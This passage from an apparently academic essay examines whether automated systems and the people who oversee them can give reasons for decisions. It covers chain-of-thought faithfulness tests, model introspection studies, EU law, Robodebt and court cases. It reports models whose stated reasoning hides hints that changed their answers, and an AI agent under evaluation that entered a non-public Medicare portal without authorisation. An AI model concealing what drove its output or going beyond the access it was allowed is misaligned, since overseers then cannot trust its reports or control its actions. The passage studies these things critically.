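Other recent studies compare what people say about an influence with its actual effect. Ren measured how closely students' reports of their reliance on ChatGPT matched what they had done with its advice. Students who reflected scored 0.59 on this index, and the others scored 0.41. Reflection also halved a measure of students' tendency to take credit for right answers and blame wrong ones on the AI or the task. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, asked 278 Americans to rate products before and after reading customer reviews and AI summaries. Participants consistently called the reviews more helpful, even when the summaries had changed their ratings more. The researchers infer that people often underestimate the influence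 of AI summaries, although a participant could find the reviews more helpful and still know that the summaries had changed her mind.

These measures show how much a machine influenced people, but not which facts they took as their reasons. *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026) examines reasons more directly. Its participants named urgency as their main reason for wanting AI help with an email, but urgency did not predict their choices, and they underestimated the importance of effort. The paper suggests that people give reasons that sound acceptable at work, much as Nisbett and Wilson's participants gave reasons that sounded plausible. However, the participants in the email study were choosing when to use a tool and had no duty to supervise it.

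The most relevant evidence about overseers comes from the pilots in the experiment by Mosier and colleagues. When they described their decisions afterwards, they tended to remember cues they would have expected to see but that had not been there. After a false warning of an engine fire, a pilot might recall other signs of fire. If he gives those signs as his reason for shutting down the engine, his account is sincere but false, and it hides that he acted on the warning alone. The experiment measures only one kind of error in people's reasons, citing something that never happened. A pilot who cites a real cue could also be wrong about his reason, if he noticed the cue only after he had decided.

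A hospital could run a fuller test on old scans, at no risk to patients. Suppose a doctor reads 40 scans, each shown with a positive or negative software output that is actually chosen at random. She diagnoses disease in 16 of the 20 scans with a positive output and in 8 of the 20 with a negative one. The two groups of scans differ only by chance, so her diagnosis depends on the output for roughly 40 per cent of the scans, or about 16. After each diagnosis, she writes down her reasons. If she mentions the output in only two of the 40 reports, then about 14 reports leave out something that decided the diagnosis, even if the medical reasons they give are sound.

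## Whether an automated system can give reasons of its own

If the doctor's reports can leave out what determined her diagnoses, it may seem better to ask the software. Language models, which are programs that generate text, will give reasons for their answers whenever they are asked. If moral accountability is the ability to give the reasons for conduct, it isn't obvious why only a human could give them.

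Gardner did not count invented reasons, so the reasons a system states must be the ones that produced its output. He also thought that explaining oneself and acting on reasons are a single ability, so a system that can explain itself should change what it does when someone shows that its reasons are bad. Somebody owes the patient an answer, so a system could be accountable to him only if it can have duties, as his doctor does. A system might meet any one of these requirements without meeting the others.

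### Testing stated reasons with hints

Many recent models write out their working, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers call the working faithful if it describes what really led to the answer. A common test is to plant an influence, see whether the answer changes, and check whether the working mentions the influence. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) used this test on 12 models that anyone can download and run.

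Each model first answered 498 multiple-choice questions, some from general academic subjects and some from graduate-level science. For each question, Young picked one of the three wrong options at random and asked again with a hint towards that option. There were six kinds of hint. One claimed that a Stanford professor believed the option was right, and another that the model itself had chosen it in an earlier conversation. The sixth only moved the option to first place and changed few answers. In all, there were 5,976 runs without hints and 35,856 with them.

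A hint counted as an influence if the model switched from another option to the one the hint suggested. The five hints given in words caused such a switch 10,276 times, in about a third of their runs. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, then judged whether the working relied on the hint, and found that it did in 7,161 cases (69.7 per cent). In the rest, the working gave different grounds for an answer that the hint had apparently changed. The share of working that relied on the hint ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent between models and had little to do with their size.

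| What the hint claimed | Answers changed | Acknowledged, by keyword method (%) | Acknowledged, by Claude's judgment (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option before | 650 | 68.6 | 35.5 |
| A professor believes it | 2,034 | 97.3 | 53.9 |
| Data attached to the question give it as the answer | 1,531 | 60.4 | 69.9 |
| The automatic grader expects it | 2,829 | 80.6 | 77.7 |
| It comes from an answer key obtained without permission | 3,232 | 88.4 | 79.4 |

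The keyword method accepted any working that contained phrases such as "professor believes", and sent only the rest to a panel of three models. The large difference for the professor suggests that the working often mentioned her and then gave other reasons for the answer. Similarly, a doctor who writes "software positive, shadow has grown" mentions the software's output without saying whether it determined her conclusion.

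Young took the six kinds of hint from a 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes Claude. They found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged influential hints only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8 per cent, perhaps because the new hints were more explicit, the model had changed, or the judge was more lenient. A single percentage is therefore weak evidence of how far to trust a model's explanations in general.

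A keyword search found acknowledgments of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the models' working but only 28.6 per cent of their final answers. Young suggests that the models suppress in their answers what they acknowledge in their working. But the models were instructed to select exactly one option, so many answers may have omitted the hint just because they were short. Either way, someone who read only the final answer, as users often do, would usually not have learned about the hint.

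The test has two weaknesses. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that models can answer the same question differently on different runs, so some answers may have moved to the suggested option by chance. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that working can be faithful without naming the hint, because the hint might steer the working towards an argument that does produce the answer. As with the shopper and her stockings, the stated reason would be true but incomplete, and the user would still want to know about the hint.

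Faithfulness also depends on the task. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that a model's written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to reach the answer. At other times the reasoning can be "performative", continuing long after the answer is settled. A long calculation is therefore better evidence of how a model reached its result than a paragraph defending a diagnosis the model could have made without writing out any reasoning.

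### Explanations that predict behaviour

A different test is whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the system will do in a slightly different case. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), models' explanations of their own answers raised the accuracy of such predictions by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. The best explanations contained real information, but corrected only about a third of the predictions that would otherwise have been wrong.

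Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, looked for odd behaviour in ordinary conversations and edited the prompts to find its cause. One user had asked Google's Gemma model to explain a short program that produces random numbers. Gemma's explanation gave the range of one function as 2 to 9, when it is 2 to 11. This kind of mistake appeared in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it appeared in one of 30. Gemma had relied on the names rather than the arithmetic. The matched pairs of patients tested the diagnostic system in the same way.

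They then trained models to predict whether such edits would change the models' own behaviour. The models improved, but perhaps only by learning facts that an outsider could learn too. To check, the researchers trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on data about themselves and about each other. Each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. The people who rated the job applicant had no advantage over outsiders either.

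When models were trained to explain themselves in their own words, the explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong. Three tools for reading a model's internal activity didn't improve predictions. If an outsider with the same data can explain a system as well as the system can, its own explanation has no special authority.

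### Reports of internal states

People seem to know some things about themselves in a way that others can't, such as that they are hungry. Philosophers call this privileged access. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) discusses a language model that wrote a sentence and then correctly reported its own temperature setting, which controls how random its output is. Song and colleagues found that the model's report, which looked like introspection, relied on cues in the sentence that any reader could use.

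In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026), a researcher at Anthropic, tried to exclude such cues by altering Claude models' activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. Lindsey recorded a model's activations for a passage in capital letters and subtracted those for a comparison text, which left a pattern that stood for "all caps". Lindsey then added this pattern to the model's activations and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1 reported one related to loudness or shouting before it had written anything that could have revealed the answer.

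Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named injected concepts about 20 per cent of the time under the best conditions. According to *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), Lindsey's production models reported no injected concepts in a hundred trials without an injection. Lindsey still calls the ability "highly unreliable" and warns that the models may have made up other details, such as the thought being unusually intense.

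Another of Lindsey's experiments resembles the card trick with the photographs. Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into Claude's reply where it made no sense, and Claude called it an accident. When Lindsey also added the pattern for "bread" to Claude's activations before that point, Claude accepted the word as intended. Its answer therefore depended partly on its earlier internal state and not only on the text, but an experimenter could also make it claim a word it had never chosen.

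Later results are divided. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), when a model was simply asked whether a concept had been injected, the probability of a "yes" was 0.3 per cent after an injection and 0.2 per cent without one, though better prompting greatly improved detection. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* cites evidence that models can't reliably tell a change to their internal states from a change to their input, so they may only be detecting that something is unusual. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) is more favourable, concluding that models process information about an internal state before they report it.

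*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) found that a model can carry an injected pattern for pain that changes its behaviour, and can be trained to name the pattern without error. Without that training, its reports were no more frequent than in matched control conditions, except in one case where they were 2.2 percentage points higher. A model can therefore contain the relevant information without using it when someone asks. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview, calls the evidence on privileged access mixed.

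Even a model that could reliably detect its own internal states would still fall well short of moral accountability. A person can notice a tune in their head and still not know why they turned down a job. To give its reasons, a model would have to report which considerations determined its output, and Lindsey's experiments don't test whether models can do this.

### Changing course after criticism

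When people explain themselves, they can learn from the reply that their reasons were bad, and act differently next time. Véliz (2021) argued in *Moral zombies* that algorithms can't do this, because nobody can persuade them with good reasons, only program them differently. If a robot offers to carry a stranger's heavy shopping, the stranger's struggle is an instruction for the robot rather than a reason to help.

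Language models make this view harder to maintain. A user who points out that the shadow was already there last year may get a different diagnosis without reprogramming anything. But a model can change its answer in reply to what someone says without responding to good reasons. In Young's experiment, the hints always favoured a wrong option, and models often followed them. Following a professor's hint can be sensible, since professors are usually right about their subjects. But the claim that a model had chosen an option before is hardly evidence for that option, yet it changed about 11 per cent of answers.

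A correction also has to last. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* points out that a manager can ask a human subordinate whether he sees why something matters, and correct him if he doesn't. A conversation with an AI agent may not change how it behaves afterwards. Its user can write the correction into its instructions, but then the user, rather than the agent, ensures that the correction has an effect.

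In *Artificial Moral Responsibility*, Tigard (2021) argues that people might still hold machines responsible. People correct and sanction one another partly to influence later conduct, and similar responses could influence machines that learn moral behaviour from experience. He admits that this falls short of the robust responsibility we ascribe to people, and that sanctions are less likely to work on a system more intelligent than we are.

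The main difficulty is that a sanction can change behaviour without any exchange of reasons. Training a dog to stay off the sofa doesn't make it accountable for having sat there. Tigard could answer, in the spirit of McGeer and Pettit, that children also learn from praise and blame before they understand the reasons behind them.

Training might also improve the explanations without improving the conduct. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) argues that training rewards models for reasons that human evaluators find acceptable, whatever happened inside the model. If doctors complain that the software's explanations sound careless, its developers may end up with more careful explanations of the same bad diagnoses. Anyone who wants to hold a machine responsible in Tigard's way therefore has to check that criticism changes the machine's decisions as well as its explanations.

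### The comparison with organisations

We already demand answers from companies and governments, which aren't human either. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, calls something an intentional agent if it represents how things are, has goals, and can act on both. Economists explain what a firm does by its goals and beliefs. List argues that if no other explanation works as well, we have provisional grounds for thinking the firm really has them. He thinks the same can hold for an AI system.

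Moral agency requires, among other things, a capacity for moral reasoning. In *Group Responsibility* (2019), List argued that some organised groups are moral agents, and that their responsibility does not reduce to that of their members. He tentatively extends this view to AI systems under certain conditions. In high-stakes settings, he would permit autonomous systems only if engineers make them moral agents or someone agrees in advance to accept liability.

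A group can have reasons of its own for a decision that most of its members reject. Suppose a committee of three doctors will approve an operation only if the tumour is growing and the patient is strong enough for surgery. One doctor believes both. The second believes only that the tumour is growing, and the third only that the patient is strong enough. Each condition gets two votes out of three, so the committee approves the operation, although two of its members would have refused.

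Each doctor on a committee can say how she voted and why, and the minutes connect the votes to the decision. A neural network has no members who can do this. A company also has money to pay compensation and officers whom a court can question. Comparing AI systems to such groups therefore supports making someone liable for an AI system more than it supports treating the system as able to explain itself.

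*Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents*, by Hakli and Mäkelä, argues that machines do not seem to be moral agents even if they have the relevant control and knowledge. List notes that they also deny the moral responsibility of collective agents, so one can accept his parallel between collective agents and machines and still conclude that neither is morally responsible. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a comment on List, objects that requiring "moral" AI is too onerous, because it is technically difficult and there are other ways to check a system's quality. It adds that a transfer of liability can plausibly fill a responsibility gap only if there are independent grounds for holding the group responsible. Even a well-justified transfer would give the doctor's patient someone to sue, but no reasons for the diagnosis.

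### Whether giving reasons requires feeling

Véliz thinks that algorithms cannot be accountable because they cannot feel. She imagines moral zombies, beings that behave exactly as people do but have no experiences. A moral zombie could rescue a stranger or betray a friend, but it would feel neither pity nor guilt. She thinks it could not understand what it means to hurt someone, because that requires some experience of pain. Its "values" would be items on a list, so it would not actually value anything and could not act for moral reasons.

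A functionalist would reply that a system is a moral agent if it behaves like one in every relevant way. Véliz answers that programmers can give a system only substitutes for moral reasons. A robot instructed never to make anyone cry, for example, would fail to vaccinate children. This is a good objection to simple rules, but it applies less clearly to language models, which can take many considerations into account without a separate rule for each.

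Her argument also covers only part of what a doctor has to explain. The growth of a shadow is evidence of disease whether or not anyone cares about the patient. If a system's output depended on that growth, and its explanation included this, the patient would have the reason he asked for, even if the system felt nothing. Feeling matters more to the moral side of the doctor's work, such as deciding how to tell a frightened man that he is ill.

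Véliz warns that if people treat algorithms as moral agents, those who design, buy and supervise them will escape responsibility. This practical worry doesn't depend on what machines can feel, and Wiles and colleagues' finding about "AI employees" gives it limited support. But people could remain accountable even if a machine were accountable too. On Gardner's view, the doctor must answer for her own part in the diagnosis, whether or not the software can explain its part.

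### What an overseer can truthfully repeat

Suppose the software classifies the patient as ill and outputs the explanation that the shadow on his lung had grown. If the doctor tells him that this is why the software reached its result, she is right only if the explanation is faithful. The result may instead have depended on the make of the scanner. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) warns that false explanations can have severe consequences in high-stakes work, because people trust a system whose reasoning only appears faithful.

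She can avoid vouching for the software by comparing the scans and giving her own reason. But if the software did rely on the scanner, the hospital has a fault it doesn't know about, and the next patient may get the same result even with no shadow.

Herbert, the human resources manager, can't deal with April's rejection so easily. If the software reports that she lacked experience, he can check how much experience she has, but not whether that was why the software rejected her. To find out whether her postcode was the reason, someone would have to run the system again with only the postcode changed, several times if its answers vary. Karvonen and colleagues put the cost of investigating one behaviour of a language model at one or two dollars in computing fees, so the test may be affordable, but Herbert would need the vendor's permission. If nobody runs the test, he can truthfully tell April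 only what reason the software gave, and that nobody has checked whether it was the actual reason.

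## Laws, inquiries and court cases in which someone had to account for an automated decision

If the vendor won't let Herbert rerun April's application with a different postcode, what April can find out depends on what the law lets her demand. A law can require the people in charge of an automated system to understand it, to be able to intervene, or to give reasons for its results, and it can require any one of these without the others. For example, a hospital could train a doctor in the software's limits and give her a button that rejects any output, but her patient would still have no right to be given reasons.

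### Oversight under the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 places its heaviest requirements on "high-risk" systems, which include software for screening job applicants and the AI in many medical devices. Article 14 of the Act requires makers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, notice malfunctions, interpret its output correctly and stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or reverse any output and stop the system safely.

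Article 14 therefore requires the overseer to have both power and understanding. The requirement of understanding resembles the knowledge half of the tracing condition, but the article does not require her to accept that others may hold her to account, or to explain a result to anyone. "Correctly interpret" could require very little understanding. A doctor who knows that eight out of ten positive results are right interprets a positive result correctly in one sense, even if she can't say what in the scan led to it.

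These rules concern what a system allows its overseer to do, so a company can comply with them even if the overseer approves every decision. Knowing about automation bias may not help overseers much, since the students in Skitka's flying task often followed their aid's wrong instructions even though they knew it could fail.

The strictest rule covers systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. Nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately verified it. This rule comes closest to ensuring that someone can give reasons for the decision, because a person who compares the faces herself can state her own grounds for the identification. But EU or national law can waive the rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum where lawmakers consider it disproportionate, and a false match can be especially harmful in those areas.

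None of this applies yet, because the European Union amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed the high-risk requirements. They will apply to recruitment software like Herbert's from 2 December 2027, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028. Systems already in use by those dates stay outside the Act unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private hospital that bought its diagnostic software in 2026 and did not significantly change it might never have to meet Article 14.

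### A right to an explanation

*Article 86* of the EU AI Act gives a person the right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from an organisation that used a high-risk system to make a decision about her. The right applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and she considers that it harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

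April would qualify, since the article covers recruitment software. It is less clear how much her would-be employer has to tell her. Herbert could describe the system's role by saying that it recommends candidates and he usually follows its recommendations. If "the main elements of the decision" include the grounds for the recommendation, he would also have to find out what they were. The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that an explanation must enable people to challenge the decision effectively. On that reading, "the software recommended it" is not enough, because it gives April nothing to dispute.

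The doctor's patient would probably not qualify under Article 86. Diagnostic software usually counts as high-risk because it is a medical device, but the article covers a separate list of uses. He also received a correct diagnosis, which he is unlikely to regard as harm. He would have to rely on ordinary medical law for an explanation. The Act's priorities happen to match those of the citizens' juries in England, whose members thought explanations mattered more in recruitment than in medicine.

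Even April's right may have little practical effect for now. It took effect on 2 August 2026 under the original timetable, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*, and the July amendments did not postpone it. But the exemption for systems already in use covers the whole Act except its outright prohibitions. Read literally, the exemption means an employer who installed recruitment software before December 2027 owes April no explanation under Article 86 until the software changes significantly. A court might find that result too odd to accept, because the article took effect earlier than the requirements for high-risk systems.

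### Talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that covers mines and blinding lasers. In 2019 its members adopted eleven guiding principles. One is that humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use weapons, because accountability cannot pass to a machine. Another calls for a responsible chain of human command and control.

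These principles place responsibility on people without specifying what those people must be able to do or know. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven warned lawmakers against this. Someone who activates an autonomous weapon may not know which target it will strike, or when and where (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026).

A group of government experts has since worked on a more detailed text. Drafts from 2025 called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", with measures such as training for operators and limits on the types of target, the area and the duration of an attack. Such limits give a commander power over the attack before it starts, and training gives her some understanding of the weapon. With both, she could explain why she sent the weapon to a particular valley for two hours, but not why it fired on one lorry there rather than another.

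By November 2026 the experts had agreed on elements of a possible instrument, but not on whether it should be binding. The treaty's five-day review conference in Geneva, which ended on 21 November, did not decide this either. According to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the experts now have two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status. The UN Secretary-General had wanted states to conclude a binding instrument by the end of 2026.

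Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach. The treaty has 128 members and works by consensus, so one objection can block a decision. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement". The International Committee of the Red Cross called it a missed opportunity, noting that a month earlier 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had supported negotiations on an instrument.

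The Red Cross wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people directly. A ban on unpredictable weapons would require a commander to understand a weapon well enough to foresee its effects before using it. Existing law already requires something similar. She must distinguish civilians from combatants and avoid disproportionate civilian harm, which she can hardly do without considering who is likely to be in the area. If an investigator later asks why she thought the attack was lawful, she should have an answer, although it will concern the attack as a whole rather than each target the weapon selected.

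### Three ways to lack an explanation

When nobody explains an automated decision, the reasons may be unknowable, meaning that nobody could discover them even with full access to the system and reasonable effort. Somebody may instead know the reasons, or be able to look them up, but withhold them. Or nobody may have looked for them, although they could be found.

The technology itself creates a gap in accountability only when no one could find out the reasons for a decision. Orders to disclose or to check can deal with secrecy and neglect, but they don't help in that case.

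### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019 the Australian government used an automated scheme, known as Robodebt, to claim back supposed overpayments of welfare. Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but tax records showed only what she had earned over a longer period, often a year. If she didn't supply evidence of her fortnightly pay, the system averaged the total over that period and assumed she had earned the average every fortnight.

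In a simplified example, a benefit pays $500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100. A woman is unemployed for 13 fortnights, reports no earnings, and correctly receives $500 each time. She then finds a job, stops claiming, and earns $2,000 a fortnight for the other 13. The system averages her $26,000 income over the whole year, which gives $1,000 a fortnight. Earnings of $1,000 would have entitled her to only $50, so the system calculates that she was overpaid $450 in each fortnight she was unemployed. It issues her a debt of $5,850, although she owes nothing.

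In 2021 Bernard Murphy, a Federal Court judge, found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people.

The scheme first required the people who received its letters to explain the difference between two sets of figures, sometimes by finding payslips that were years old. Any official who knew the formula could have told the woman in the example why the system calculated that she owed $5,850. It had treated half her year's wages as if she had earned them while she was unemployed. That explanation is easy to understand, but it is plainly no reason to think she owes the money.

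In 2014 lawyers at the social services department had already advised that averaging income in this way did not fit the law. The proposal that went to cabinet the next year nevertheless stated that no new legislation was needed. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled that an average could not prove a debt. The government did not appeal, and because the tribunal did not publish such decisions, other people with the same kind of debt had little chance of learning about the ruling. In 2018 an outside law firm drafted advice that the practice was unlawful, and the department left it as a draft.

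The government stopped relying on averages alone in November 2019 and conceded in court that one such debt had no lawful basis. A Royal Commission under Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, later questioned ministers and officials in public, providing the sort of forum that public accountability requires. Its 2023 report called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

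Scott Morrison, who took the proposal to cabinet as social services minister and later became prime minister, told the Commission that he had relied on his officials' advice that no new law was needed. Like the doctor's answer, this was a reason for trusting a source. The Commission did not accept it. Officials had told him in an earlier briefing that the plan might require a change in the law, and the Commission found that he had allowed cabinet to be misled because he failed to ask why the advice had changed. Morrison rejected the finding.

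Ministers can often reasonably rely on officials, since no minister can check every legal opinion. But that reliance is a poor justification once the minister has seen a specific sign that something is wrong. Similarly, the doctor can justify relying on her software by citing its record until she notices that the shadow on a scan has not grown.

The reasons behind Robodebt could all be known. The system did simple arithmetic, and officials knew of the legal objection but did not tell the people who were paying. The Commission found that Morrison had not sought an explanation when he had cause to. The scheme supports Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's view that opaque software is only one source of the moral accountability gap.

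The government refunded the money it had collected on these debts, and in September 2025 agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation. The Commission recommended that departments explain automated decisions in plain language, give people a clear way to seek review, and let independent experts examine the underlying rules. Those recommendations would work well for another scheme like Robodebt, whose rules were short enough to read, but outsiders would learn much less from the published internal numbers of a neural network.

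### The customer refused a phone contract

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because she had failed an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit-checking firm. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a commentary on the case, her credit score was good, so she had particular reason to ask what had happened.

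The operator could explain its own conduct by saying that it relied on the check, but the customer had to ask Dun & Bradstreet why she had failed. The EU's data protection law entitled her to "meaningful information about the logic involved". An Austrian court held that the firm had neither given her this information nor adequately explained why it couldn't. The court that had to enforce the ruling did not know what the firm had to tell her, so it referred the question to the Court of Justice of the European Union.

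The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on the case in February 2025. According to its summary of the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the firm must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" so that the customer can understand which of her personal data it used and how. Giving her the algorithm would not be enough, because she could not be expected to understand it. One appropriate method might be to tell her how much the result would have changed if her personal data had been different.

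The court requires an explanation of the principles actually applied, so a plausible account of how credit checks generally work is not enough. Researchers apply the same standard to a language model when they test whether its stated reasoning is faithful. Telling the customer what would have changed the result also gives her the kind of information that the matched pairs of patients provided.

But this method lets a firm choose which reasons to give. Suppose a scoring system requires 100 points and a customer has 92. She lost ten points because she moved house within the past year and another ten because she is under 25. The firm could truthfully tell her that she would have passed if she had not moved, and leave out that she would also have passed if she were older. She might want to challenge the age deduction as discrimination. The court's requirement that she understand how the firm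 used her data should rule out this omission, but she would need some way of discovering it.

Austrian law generally excluded access to information that would reveal a trade secret. The court also held that a country cannot impose such a blanket exclusion. A firm that believes its explanation would reveal protected information must give that information to a court or the data protection authority, which then weighs the firm's interests against the customer's. A judge may therefore be able to check the firm's reasons even when the customer doesn't learn them.

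On the available facts, Dun & Bradstreet had the data and the procedure, so it knew the reasons, or at least could have found them, and withheld them. The judgment would be harder to apply to a firm that did not know how its model used the data. Such a firm could still vary the data and report what happened to the score, as Karvonen and colleagues did with prompts, so it could not claim ignorance until it had tried.

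The Court of Justice interprets EU law and leaves the national court to decide the dispute, so the judgment did not give the customer her explanation. Her case had taken two rounds of litigation in Austria and a hearing in Luxembourg, which few people would go through over a phone contract.

### The five cases that did not exist

In *Frederick Ayinde v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025), two judges of the English High Court considered how five invented cases had come to appear in a legal document. Ayinde was homeless and had sued his local council for temporary accommodation. His barrister, who was still in training, cited the five cases. One of them, *El Gendi*, had a reference number that belonged to a dispute about a charity's business rates. The barrister also stated that the council had a duty to house Ayinde during a review, although the statute says only that it "may" do so.

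The council's solicitor could not find the cases and asked for copies. After a month, the law centre representing Ayinde sent a reply that the barrister had drafted. It called the mistakes "cosmetic errors" that were "easily explained", but did not explain them and denied any obligation to do so. Mr Justice Ritchie later called that denial "quite wrong".

At a hearing in April 2025, the barrister said that she kept copies of cases in a box and a list of what each had decided, and that she had dragged *El Gendi* from the list into the document. Ritchie replied that nobody can photocopy a case that doesn't exist. He found that she had included the cases without caring whether they were real. He ordered her and the law centre to pay the council £2,000 each and required that they be referred to their professional regulators.

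Her account had changed by the time the case reached the High Court panel in May. She said there had never been a box and her list came from websites. She could not produce the list, because a senior colleague had advised her to delete it. She denied using AI for her research, but the evening before the hearing she added that she might have read AI-generated summaries in search results without realising what they were. Her lawyers offered no evidence that the five cases had come from such summaries.

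The judges concluded that she had not given "a coherent explanation for what happened". They thought she had either deliberately included false citations or used AI and falsely denied it, and either would be contempt of court. This met the threshold for starting contempt proceedings, but they decided not to start them, partly because such proceedings could not easily settle the disputed facts. New Law Journal's *Hazards of gen AI & fictitious cases* (2025) notes that a lawyer in a second case, which the court heard at the same time, also avoided contempt proceedings.

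The case is useful mainly as evidence of what courts expect from a person who relies on a source. It is little evidence of how AI software behaves, since nobody established that AI produced the citations. The judges held that a lawyer who uses AI for research must check the results against authoritative records, just as she must check the work of a trainee. The barrister could have searched the National Archives' website. The court was asking why she had told it that *El Gendi* was a real case, which an honest barrister would have answered by saying that she had read it, so the court did not need to know why a language model might write "*El Gendi*".

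Relying on an automated system is a weak excuse when its output is easy to check. A doctor who could compare two scans in less than a minute has little excuse for not doing so, but a doctor whose software combines thousands of measurements that she could never check by eye has a better one.

The failure began when the barrister did not check that the cases existed. The law centre did not normally check its barristers' citations either. Its staff thought that the council's letters concerned minor errors, although the council had stated plainly in the second letter that the cases did not exist. The court could not tell whether the barrister later withheld the explanation of where the cases came from or had lost track of it. She later found a real case about homelessness and suggested that she had meant to cite it. The judges thought that this claim, taken literally, was not credible. A real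 case that supported her argument might have shown that the argument was sound, but it would not have explained where the nonexistent *El Gendi* case came from.

The law centre's paralegal did have a satisfactory explanation. The centre's reply had gone out under her name, so Ritchie had reason to think she was partly to blame. Internal emails from the time later showed that the barrister had written the reply and that the paralegal's supervisor had approved it after asking the paralegal only to change "me" and "I" to "we". The judges found that she was not at fault in any way. Without the emails, they would have had to weigh her word against a reply sent in her name.

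Gardner worried that fear of punishment makes people deny responsibility instead of explaining themselves. The court's approach partly guards against this, because judges deciding how to respond to false citations consider whether the lawyer gave an immediate, full and truthful explanation. A lawyer who admits the mistake at once can therefore expect less severe treatment. The judges also warned heads of chambers and managing partners that courts will in future ask what they have done to prevent such mistakes. Those leaders should be able to explain the training and supervision they provided even if they know nothing about a particular citation.

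### The agent in the Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026 an AI agent running on an unreleased model that OpenAI was evaluating gained access to non-public statistics in a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*, OpenAI said that the model had been searching for answers and had not obtained personal health records. The company discovered the breach in August, while reviewing past training incidents after its agents had hacked Hugging Face, an American technology firm. It told the Australian government on 10 September, twelve weeks after the breach, by emailing a publicly available address.

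Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, appeared before a parliamentary committee in Sydney on 6 October. Sam Altman, the head of the company, had declined to attend. Kwon apologised, called the company's response "not good enough", and gave two explanations for what its staff had done.

The first concerned the delay. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* quotes him as saying that the company wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting the organisations affected. The second concerned whom the company chose to contact. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that he thought staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and wanted to contact their technical counterparts, not ministers.

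In Gardner's terms, both are attempts at an excuse. Kwon conceded that the company should have acted differently and described beliefs that had made its conduct seem sensible at the time. The committee's chair, Jo Briskey, still called the incident "utterly unacceptable". Kwon's second explanation also began with "I think people were thinking", so he was reporting what he believed other people's reasons were. The staff who wrote the email could have spoken with more authority, and the committee could have compared their accounts with messages from the time.

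None of this explains why the agent entered the portal. It was apparently searching for answers, but a person with the same aim might have stopped at a page that was closed to the public. To find out what made the difference, engineers could rerun the agent on the same task in a copy of the portal, changing one thing at a time, such as putting the information on a public page or adding a clear notice that access was restricted. If the agent stopped whenever it met such a notice, they would have something to tell the Australians. If its behaviour varied unpredictably whatever they changed, the reasons might really be unknowable.

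The human failures are easier to classify. Between June and August, nobody at OpenAI sought an explanation, because nobody there knew about the breach. From August to 10 September, the company knew about it but did not tell the people affected. Kwon said this was because it wanted to learn more first. Under Kiener's account of strict answerability, OpenAI would owe Australia an answer even if it had taken every reasonable precaution. It could have given part of that answer in August by reporting what had happened and admitting that it did not yet know why. Kwon told the committee that it was better to inform people "even with partial information".

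OpenAI has since begun monitoring models in real time during training tests, with an alarm for unauthorised use of the internet. Kwon said this had enabled the company to alert the state of New South Wales to another breach within 48 hours. OpenAI was also reviewing its agents' activity back to November 2025 and had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents. It said it would welcome a law making reporting compulsory, which the Australian government was considering. The government was also examining whether the breach had broken the law. Its own handling came under scrutiny, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that emails and texts revealed delays and worries in Canberra.

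### What case records leave out

None of the four cases clearly involved unknowable reasons, though the behaviour of OpenAI's agent may have.

| Case | Unknowable | Known but withheld | Never sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | No | Yes, the legal advice against averaging | Yes, by the minister |
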